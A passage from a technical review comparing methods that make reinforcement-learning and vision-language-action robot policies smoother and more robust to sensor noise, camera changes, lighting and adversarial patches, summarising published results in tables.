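which measures how fast the probability of the chosen action changes with the input. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ and a table of slopes $J$, this averages to the sum of all the squared slopes divided by $\sigma^2$. For the linear policy with gains 3 and 1, that is $10/\sigma^2$. A worst-case penalty over a Euclidean ball would depend only on the gain of 3.

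The gradient penalty is also more likely than the worst-case penalty to miss a jump in the policy's action. In the pole example, suppose the network jumps from left to right over offsets within 1 mm of the centre. Only 0.1% of the offsets lie on this steep part, so a batch of a few hundred states will often include none of them, and the gradient penalty will then be zero. A worst-case search with a radius of 0.1 m can detect the jump from about 10% of the offsets. The gradient penalty may therefore leave a jump in place, whether it is useful or dangerous.

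The gradient penalty requires second derivatives, so one update takes about as much computation as an update with a single search step. It saves computation only compared with longer searches. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty, which uses too much graphics memory, with a limit on how much each layer can stretch an input. The paper tests this method in simulation and on a real humanoid.

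Chen, He and colleagues ran policies trained with the same penalty weight on four real humanoid models. The robots walked on smooth, soft and rough ground with similar jitter on each, and recovered from pushes. No test added errors to the sensor readings. In simulation, policies trained with the penalty earned a return of 26.0, close to the 26.6 from the usual approach of rewarding smooth movement, and had less action jitter (3.2 against 5.7).

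Panchal and colleagues got a less favourable result in their own simulation, where the legs' commands changed about 50% faster with the gradient penalty than with smoothness rewards. The arms' commands were equally smooth with both methods. Each team compared the penalty with a method it wanted to improve on or replace, and either may have tuned the settings differently. *DAMP* (2026) still uses the penalty, adding it unchanged to a new method for humanoid walking.

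### Penalising differences under random noise

CAPS is another cheap method, introduced by Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. It adds two terms to the loss:

$$\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\| + \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\|, \qquad \bar s_t \sim N(s_t,\sigma).$$

The first term penalises differences between successive actions. The second compares the action at a state with the action when random noise is added to the reading. The noisy input needs one more forward and backward pass, so an update takes about twice as much network computation as ordinary training, compared with three times for a single search step.

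Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone, whose policy had to follow commanded rotation speeds. The table gives the average tracking error and electric current in flight. Neuroflight is an earlier neural controller, and PID is a standard controller without a neural network.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 |
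| Successive-action term only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Random-noise term only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.3 | 4.9 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, and all the policies Mysore and colleagues trained were safe to fly. But the PID controller used only about a third as much current as Neuroflight and tracked commands more accurately than CAPS. The random-noise term alone gave the weakest tracking. Mysore and colleagues expected Shen and colleagues' worst-case penalty to behave like this term but couldn't get the code to test it.

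Smoothing the motor commands with a filter would take even less computation. But Mysore and colleagues found that adding a filter after training can make a network overshoot, because the network has learned to control a robot that responds immediately. On a simple task, one filter caused a complete loss of control. Chen, He and colleagues included a filter during training and got a lower return than with their penalty.

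### Comparing the methods on the same tasks

Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, compared seven smoothing methods with ordinary PPO, training nine policies for each method on each of eight tasks. The smoothness score combines the size and frequency of changes in the motor commands, and lower scores mean smoother control. The table gives results for a lunar lander and a simulated hand turning a cube. Scores are comparable only within a task.

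| Method | Hand: return | Hand: smoothness score | Lander: return | Lander: smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,025 | 1.82 | 170 | 6.24 |
| CAPS | 4,421 | 1.63 | −117 | 2.20 |
| L2C2 | 5,190 | 1.64 | 192 | 5.43 |
| Spectral normalisation of the last layer | 166 | 0.09 | −126 | 3.90 |
| LipsNet | 4,784 | 1.77 | 114 | 5.50 |
| LipsNet with L2C2 | 4,913 | 1.57 | −281 | 0.95 |

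The smoothest policies on these two tasks scored worst. Christmann and colleagues suggest that training on the lander settled on smooth actions before the policy had learned the task. They recommend LipsNet with L2C2 for simulation, citing a 26.8% improvement in smoothness and at most a 2.8% loss in return, but those figures exclude the lander.

They also ran the methods on a real four-legged robot, measuring six seconds of movement per task. All the methods performed about equally well. The differences in smoothness were smaller than in simulation because the team had trained the real robot's policies with random variations in physics and random sensor noise, which already made them smoother. L2C2, with or without LipsNet, gave the best balance overall. The team did not test any method against deliberately chosen sensor errors.

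### Building the limit into the network

Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Applied to every layer, it bounds the policy's slope in every state, including states that training never visits. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) presents newer layer designs with tighter bounds. A loose bound makes the network flatter than the designer intended, which limits its ability to respond more than necessary. Christmann and colleagues normalised only the last layer, so their policies had no bound on the whole network, and they fixed that layer's limit at 1 on every task. The simulated hand's failure may therefore reflect an unsuitable limit more than a problem with bounded networks.

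*LipsNet* chooses the limit during training. In the version that Christmann and colleagues tested, the output is

$$K(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + \varepsilon},$$

where $f$ is an ordinary network, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $K$ is a small second network that sets the local steepness. An extra loss term pushes $K$ down. The robot has to compute the slopes of $f$ for every command, so part of the cost continues after training. The worst-case penalty adds no cost once the policy is running.

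In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a filter that learns which frequencies in recent sensor readings are noise. The filter can remove rapid flicker, but a constant sensor offset would still get through. They report better noise robustness than earlier methods in simulation and on real systems.

Limits built into the policy network do not remove all the unsteadiness that a learning algorithm produces. In *POISE* (2026), adding a penalty on the critic made LipsNet policies up to 4.3 times smoother and LipsNet++ policies up to 13 times smoother. The return rose on the lunar lander but fell on the hopper and the walker.

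### Smoothing the critic and searching for bad states

Chen, Liu and colleagues instead apply worst-case search to PPO's estimate of how good an action was, replacing the next state with the nearby state that the critic rates lowest. If the critic values the next state at 300 but the worst state within the radius at 250, the estimate uses 250. The robot therefore learns to keep away from states that are close to bad ones. A second term penalises the critic's slopes, because a jagged critic would make the search find bad states that don't exist.

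This protects the robot against unexpected physical conditions, such as added weight, but does not limit how much a sensor error can change its commands. On a four-legged Unitree Go2, the strongest critic penalty lowered the critic's estimated local Lipschitz constant by 97% but the policy's by only 28%. This fits the earlier calculation that smoothing a critic only weakly smooths the policy.

The search itself did not help on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows the average return under normal physics and the lowest average return under the largest tested changes to the robot's mass and friction. Both search methods use a radius of 0.003.

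| Training method | Normal physics | Most changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 6,340 | 4,005 |
| Search only | 5,998 | 3,764 |
| Search with smoothed critic | 6,985 | 4,223 |

The search alone did worse than ordinary PPO at all five radii whenever the physics had changed. Also smoothing the critic more than made up for the drop in performance, but nobody tested a smoothed critic without the search, so the search may have contributed nothing.

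Chen, Liu and colleagues tested their policy on a real Go2 carrying added loads of 2 and 4 kg. Its actions changed less from step to step than those of ordinary PPO in all six tests, but it followed the commanded speed more accurately in only three. They did not test sensor errors. They excluded the commands, the clock signal and the robot's previous actions from the search for worst-case input errors, since no sensor measures them. Excluding these inputs from the output-change penalty would improve it too, because the penalty otherwise makes a robot slower to obey new commands.

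### Where is the worst-case search worth its cost?

The table compares the main methods. The cost is the extra network computation in training, unless stated otherwise.

| Method | What it limits | Extra cost | Physical robot | Errors and disturbances tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case output-change penalty | Largest output change near each training state, if the search finds it | Two passes per search step, plus two | None in the experiments described here | Random and deliberately chosen sensor errors |
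| Gradient penalty | Average squared slope at training states | Second derivatives and more memory | Four humanoid models | Uneven ground and pushes |
| CAPS | Average change under noise and between successive states | About two passes | Quadrotor | Ordinary flight |
| LipsNet | Local steepness of the network | Slopes computed for every command, also on the robot | Four-legged robot | Random noise, and chosen errors in simulated imitation |
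| Smoothed critic with state search | Mainly the critic's slopes | Ten search steps through the critic | Four-legged robot | Changed mass, friction and load |

Searching for the worst-case error is most justified when someone might deliberately alter the sensor readings, or when a policy has so many inputs that random noise rarely produces the harmful combination. The worst-case penalty more than doubled the return of Zhang and colleagues' PPO walker under attack. That experiment compared it with no penalty, so a penalty that needs less computation might have achieved the same.

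Zhao and colleagues compared training with the worst-case search to training with random noise. The search more than halved their simulated arm's positioning error, but they did not test either policy against deliberately chosen errors. In Wu and colleagues' imitation tests, by contrast, LipsNet gave far more protection than a worst-case penalty, though they had not adjusted the penalty's weight for each robot.

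If the aim is to reduce motor wear, heat or shaking, none of these experiments shows that searching for the worst-case error does better than the penalties that need less computation. But skipping the search can save little time, since the worst-case penalty added only about an hour to HalfCheetah's training in the 2026 tests.

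## Does the idea work for policies that act on camera images and instructions?

Penalising changes in output can help policies that read camera images and written instructions, but engineers have to choose the input errors carefully. The best evidence comes from a 2026 experiment that trained a robot policy to respond alike to two camera views of the same scene. The policy then coped better when the camera moved. The experiment sampled the views at random rather than searching for the worst one. Other 2026 studies show that a policy can learn to ignore information its task needs, and that a disturbance can spoil a task even after the disturbance ends.

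### From images and words to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that turns camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint readings into robot commands. Developers typically start from a network already trained on pictures and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, pick each command from a list of discrete values. Others, such as π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, output a chunk of continuous commands using flow matching, a method related to the diffusion policies described earlier.

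Flow matching turns random numbers into commands step by step. Suppose the right command is 2 and the random starting number is 0.5. In training, the network learns to predict the velocity at points on the straight line between the two numbers. This velocity is the start minus the command, or −1.5. To produce a command, the computer starts at 0.5 and moves against the velocity in four equal steps, to 0.875, 1.25, 1.625 and finally 2.

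If a different camera image changed the velocity to −1.4 at every step, the resulting command would be 1.9, so a change of 0.1 in the velocity changes the command by 0.1. In a real network, the velocity also depends on the point reached so far, so a difference can grow or shrink from step to step. An output-change penalty for such a policy can compare the velocities for two inputs at the same point, so that the random start doesn't affect the comparison.

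### Why a ball of pixel errors is the wrong set

The box and ball error sets from earlier sections suit joint sensors but not cameras. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and common camera errors change many of them together.

Moving a camera enough to shift the picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white. A box that lets each pixel change by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps doesn't contain that change. Brighter light changes nearly every pixel. A printed patch affects only the pixels it covers, but it can change them completely. *CertVLA* (2026), which certifies policies against patches, therefore defines its set of input errors as any content inside one region of limited size.

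Making the ball larger causes a different problem. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to about 87. A ball with that radius also contains any version of the image with an object of that size removed. A penalty over the whole ball would train the policy to act the same whether or not the object is there.

Distance works even less well for instructions. Replacing "black bowl" with "ebony bowl" keeps the task the same, but replacing "red" with "blue" sends the robot to a different object, even though both edits change only one word. The instruction also stays the same for the whole task, so a misreading can affect every action.

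A better set of input changes contains those that leave the right action unchanged. Somebody has to decide which changes those are. Gradient methods can't easily search over camera positions or sentences, so researchers sample changes or choose them from a list.

### RobustVLA: choosing among kinds of error

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) first tested existing models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, under 17 kinds of disturbance to the motor commands, camera images, surroundings or instruction. Errors in the motor commands hurt performance the most. Noise of 2.5% of the largest allowed value cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made the model fail completely.

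Their training method adds two terms to the ordinary flow-matching loss. The output term changes the demonstrated action by up to 0.03 per command, in whichever way raises the loss most, and trains the network on the changed action. Three steps of projected gradient ascent find the change. Let $e$ be the gap between the predicted and correct velocity for one command. If we ignore the effect of the changed action on the network's input, the worst change gives a loss of

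$$(|e| + 0.03)^2 = e^2 + 0.06\,|e| + 0.0009.$$

In this calculation, this term adds the same pull on the weights at every gap. It doubles the pull of the plain squared error at a gap of 0.03 but adds only 10% at a gap of 0.3, so it matters most where the network already fits well. Guo and colleagues say instead that it penalises outliers, the actions that the network fits badly. The term also does not limit how much the commands change when the camera image changes.

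The input term deals with images and instructions. For an altered observation $\omega(o)$, it is

$$\|v(A^\tau, \omega(o)) - u\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's velocity, $A^\tau$ is a point on the line between the random start and the action, and $u$ is the correct velocity, computed from the demonstrated action. The term therefore compares the policy with the demonstration and not with its own output on the clean image. Guo and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues' penalty as an inspiration and call their objective TRADES, but both of those methods compare a model with itself. The input term is ordinary adversarial training with a known label, added to the loss on clean inputs.

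To choose the kind of alteration, they use a multi-armed bandit, a method named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to play next. The reward for each kind is how much it raises the loss. At training step $n$, the method picks the kind with the highest value of

$$r + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m}},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $m$ is how often training has already used that kind, and $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose that after 100 steps, blur has a reward of 1.0 from 40 uses and rotation has 0.5 from 5 uses. Their scores are 1.34 and 1.46, so training tries rotation next, because it knows less about it. (The paper's algorithm listing gives the bandit the negative of the loss, which would favour the mildest kind. The formula in the text fits the stated aim.) A short gradient search then adds pixel noise of up to 8 brightness steps.

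The table averages the published success rates, in percent, by the part of the system that each disturbance affected.

| Disturbed part | π0 | Output term only | Input term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands (5 kinds) | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Camera images (6 kinds) | 62.6 | 62.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3 kinds) | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 76.9 |
| Instruction (3 kinds) | 80.9 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 88.5 |
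| All 17 kinds | 62.6 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 76.6 |

The output term accounts for nearly all of the gain on commands, and the input term for nearly all of the gain on images. The gain on instructions is harder to explain because neither term produced it alone. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so part of this gain may be chance. Without disturbances, the success rate barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.5%.

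Keeping both terms but picking the kind of alteration at random instead of with the bandit helped much less, and the average was 69.3%. Training only on randomly altered inputs gave an average of 61.8%, slightly below π0.

On a real arm with 25 demonstrations of a bowl-lifting task, the method succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials, compared with 37.5% for π0. With 100 demonstrations, the rates were 95% and 65%, so more data closed only part of the gap. None of the 17 kinds of disturbance involved a search for errors that would defeat the particular policy. The tests therefore provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, although the training includes a worst-case search.

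A different method with the same name, *RobustVLA* (2025), continues training a VLA with reinforcement learning. It uses the gradient penalty from the humanoid work in the previous section, capped so that a few states with large gradients can't dominate.

### Penalising disagreement between two camera views

The closest counterpart of the output-change penalty is a method from Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They reset a simulator to states from LIBERO demonstrations and rendered each state twice, once from the usual camera position and once from a different one. This gave 338,575 pairs of images with the same right action. Training fits both images to the demonstrated action and adds

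$$\lambda\,\|v(x_t, t \mid o_0) - v(x_t, t \mid o_p)\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is a point on the line at stage $t$, and $o_0$ and $o_p$ are the two views together with the same instruction and joint readings. The penalty uses no label. Its perturbation set contains camera positions instead of pixel errors.

Fitting both views to one action already discourages disagreement. For any two predictions $v_0$ and $v_p$ with the average $\bar v$,

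$$\|v_0-u\|^2 + \|v_p-u\|^2 = 2\,\|\bar v-u\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|v_0-v_p\|^2.$$

Guo and colleagues' loss on clean and altered inputs therefore also implicitly penalizes changes in the output. The extra term in the camera method raises the weight on this penalty to about 2.8 times its ordinary value at the chosen $\lambda$ of 0.1.

That increase made a clear difference. A π0.5 policy trained only with the usual camera succeeded in 16.8% of trials with a moved camera. Training on the paired images without the extra term raised this to 79.8%, and adding the term raised it to 87.2%. Each of the last two figures is an average over three training runs, and the worst run with the term beat the best run without it. With the usual camera, the success rates were 94.2% with the term and 93.6% without it, so adding the term did not measurably reduce performance there.

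The team then paired each image with a view of a different state, but only in the extra term. Success fell to 25.8% with a moved camera and 50.8% with the usual camera. The term now pulled the commands for unrelated states together, which conflicted with the demonstrations. Smoothness alone therefore does not explain the benefit. In earlier exploratory runs with correct pairs, too large a weight on the term also reduced success, from about 81% at weights of 0.05 and 0.1 to 74% at 0.2 and 68% at 0.5.

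When the training pairs covered only some camera positions, the term still helped at new horizontal angles, distances and rotations. However, it lowered success at a new camera height in both runs, and it also lowered success with the usual camera.

On a real robot, successes from unseen camera positions rose from 48 to 67 out of 90 trials. The two policies did equally well from the training positions. In both simulation and reality, the researchers hid the robot's wrist camera, which would have given an undisturbed view, so the success rates are not comparable with those of complete systems.

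The flow-matching stages at which training compares the two views may also matter. According to *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026), many VLAs train mostly at the noisy early stages, with fewer examples of nearly finished actions. A penalty sampled the same way would rarely act on the last steps. Huang, Wei and colleagues sampled the later stages more often.

### Learning to ignore colour

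A policy trained to ignore a change can't use the information that the change alters. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) shows this with lighting. A coloured spotlight, tuned to be as disruptive as possible, cut a SmolVLA policy's success on one set of LIBERO tasks from 81.2% to zero. Retraining the policy on images with randomly changed colours, the usual remedy, kept its success rate at 78.8% under the spotlight and appeared to solve the problem.

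The researchers then removed all colour from the images. The original policy's success fell to zero, but the retrained policy still succeeded in 80.1% of trials, the same as with colour. It had stopped using colour, but this was not apparent from its LIBERO results because those tasks seldom require telling apart objects that differ only in colour.

The team tested the policies on a real arm by asking them to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Their remedy, ChromaGuard, still varied brightness and colour strength in training but kept the hue fixed. The table shows the success rates over 80 trials.

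| SmolVLA training | Ordinary light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random colour changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |

In ordinary light, about 90% of the second policy's failures came from grasping the wrong ball. The image changes used in training caused this. Shifting the hue by a third of the color wheel can make a red ball look blue, but the robot is still trained to fetch it as the red one, so no policy can fit such examples by relying on hue.

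This experiment used random image changes and demonstrated actions, without an output-change penalty. A penalty over the same image changes would have the same effect, since it would train the policy to give the same command whether the ball looked red or blue. In earlier sections, policies responded too weakly because the penalty was too strong. Here, even a moderate penalty would push the policy the wrong way, because some of the image changes alter the right action.

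How well ChromaGuard worked depended on the model. With π0.5, its success rate in ordinary light was only 51.3%, about the same as picking a ball at random, and in every failure the robot picked the wrong colour. Without ChromaGuard, π0.5 did no better, at 47.5%, so the weakness probably came from the original model.

### Protection against one attack does not cover the next

The choice of set also determines which deliberate attacks a policy can resist. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained against adversarial patches, which are small image regions designed to make the policy fail. On one set of LIBERO tasks, an OpenVLA policy trained against one family of patches succeeded in 60.4% of trials with patches from that family, but in only 2.8% with patches from a second family. A different training method, SARF, gave success rates of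 74.6% and 73.0%, respectively.

Testing defended policies with patches made for the original policy also overstates their protection. With patches redesigned for each defended policy, success on long tasks fell from 85.2% to 43.8% for a policy that had trained against patches on those tasks. On a shorter set of tasks, success fell only from 96.2% to 85.4%.

Printed patches placed in front of a real arm cut the average success rate of undefended policies from 68.0% to 20.3%. Training against patches raised the rate under attack to 48.5%. This training changes the weights in a policy's image-processing layers, and adding the changes from other tasks' policies to a policy for a new task gave a success rate of 45.8% without any attack training on that task. At least part of what these policies learn is therefore not specific to one task.

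### Damage that outlasts the disturbance

All the penalties in this section compare outputs at one moment. But a robot that has received wrong commands for two seconds is no longer where it would have been, even if its camera image is now clean. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They put an adversarial patch into the images of an OpenVLA-OFT policy, a faster version of OpenVLA that outputs commands in chunks of eight. After a set number of chunks, they removed the patch and let the policy continue.

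Any disturbance might make a task harder to finish, so they ran matched comparisons in the same episodes. One used a patch of the same size with random content. The other two used clean images but added errors to the commands, with the same average size at every chunk as the errors the adversarial patch caused. In one of these, the errors had a new random direction at each chunk, and in the other they kept one direction for the whole episode. The table shows how often the policy still finished the task after five chunks, or two seconds, from when the patch began to affect its commands.

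| Disturbance before removal | Long tasks | Shorter tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Patch with random content | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Command errors of equal size, changing direction | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Command errors of equal size, one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

The last three rows have command errors of the same size, apart from clipping at the motors' limits. A penalty on the average size of the change would be about the same for all three, yet the adversarial patch left the robot far less able to recover. A constant error direction, which did extra harm to the falling robot in an earlier section, does not explain the damage either. The team did not find the mechanism. All the failures were timeouts, and none were due to objects leaving the workspace.

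Action chunks give the policy few chances to recover from a wrong reading. It takes only five readings in two seconds, so one wrong reading determines eight commands before the policy takes another.

The same team trained a recovery version of the policy to act on a patched image as the original policy would on the clean one. The training penalises output changes from a fixed target, much as virtual adversarial training does, at states the attack had led the robot into. They switched to this version partway through an attack and left the patch in place. On the long tasks, the success rate was 47.4% when they switched after one chunk and 20.5% when they switched after five, compared with 7.7% without a defence. On the shorter tasks, the corresponding rates were 88.1%, 39.3% and 21.4%.

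Training on patched images from the ordinary demonstrations worked about as well, with 48.7% and 21.8% on the long tasks. Penalised policies may fail under attack because their training states all lie on the expert's path, as the section on imitation discussed. Adding states off that path brought no clear benefit in this test, but 26 to 28 episodes per training run may have been too few to detect a modest one. The study covers one family of patches and related models in simulation.
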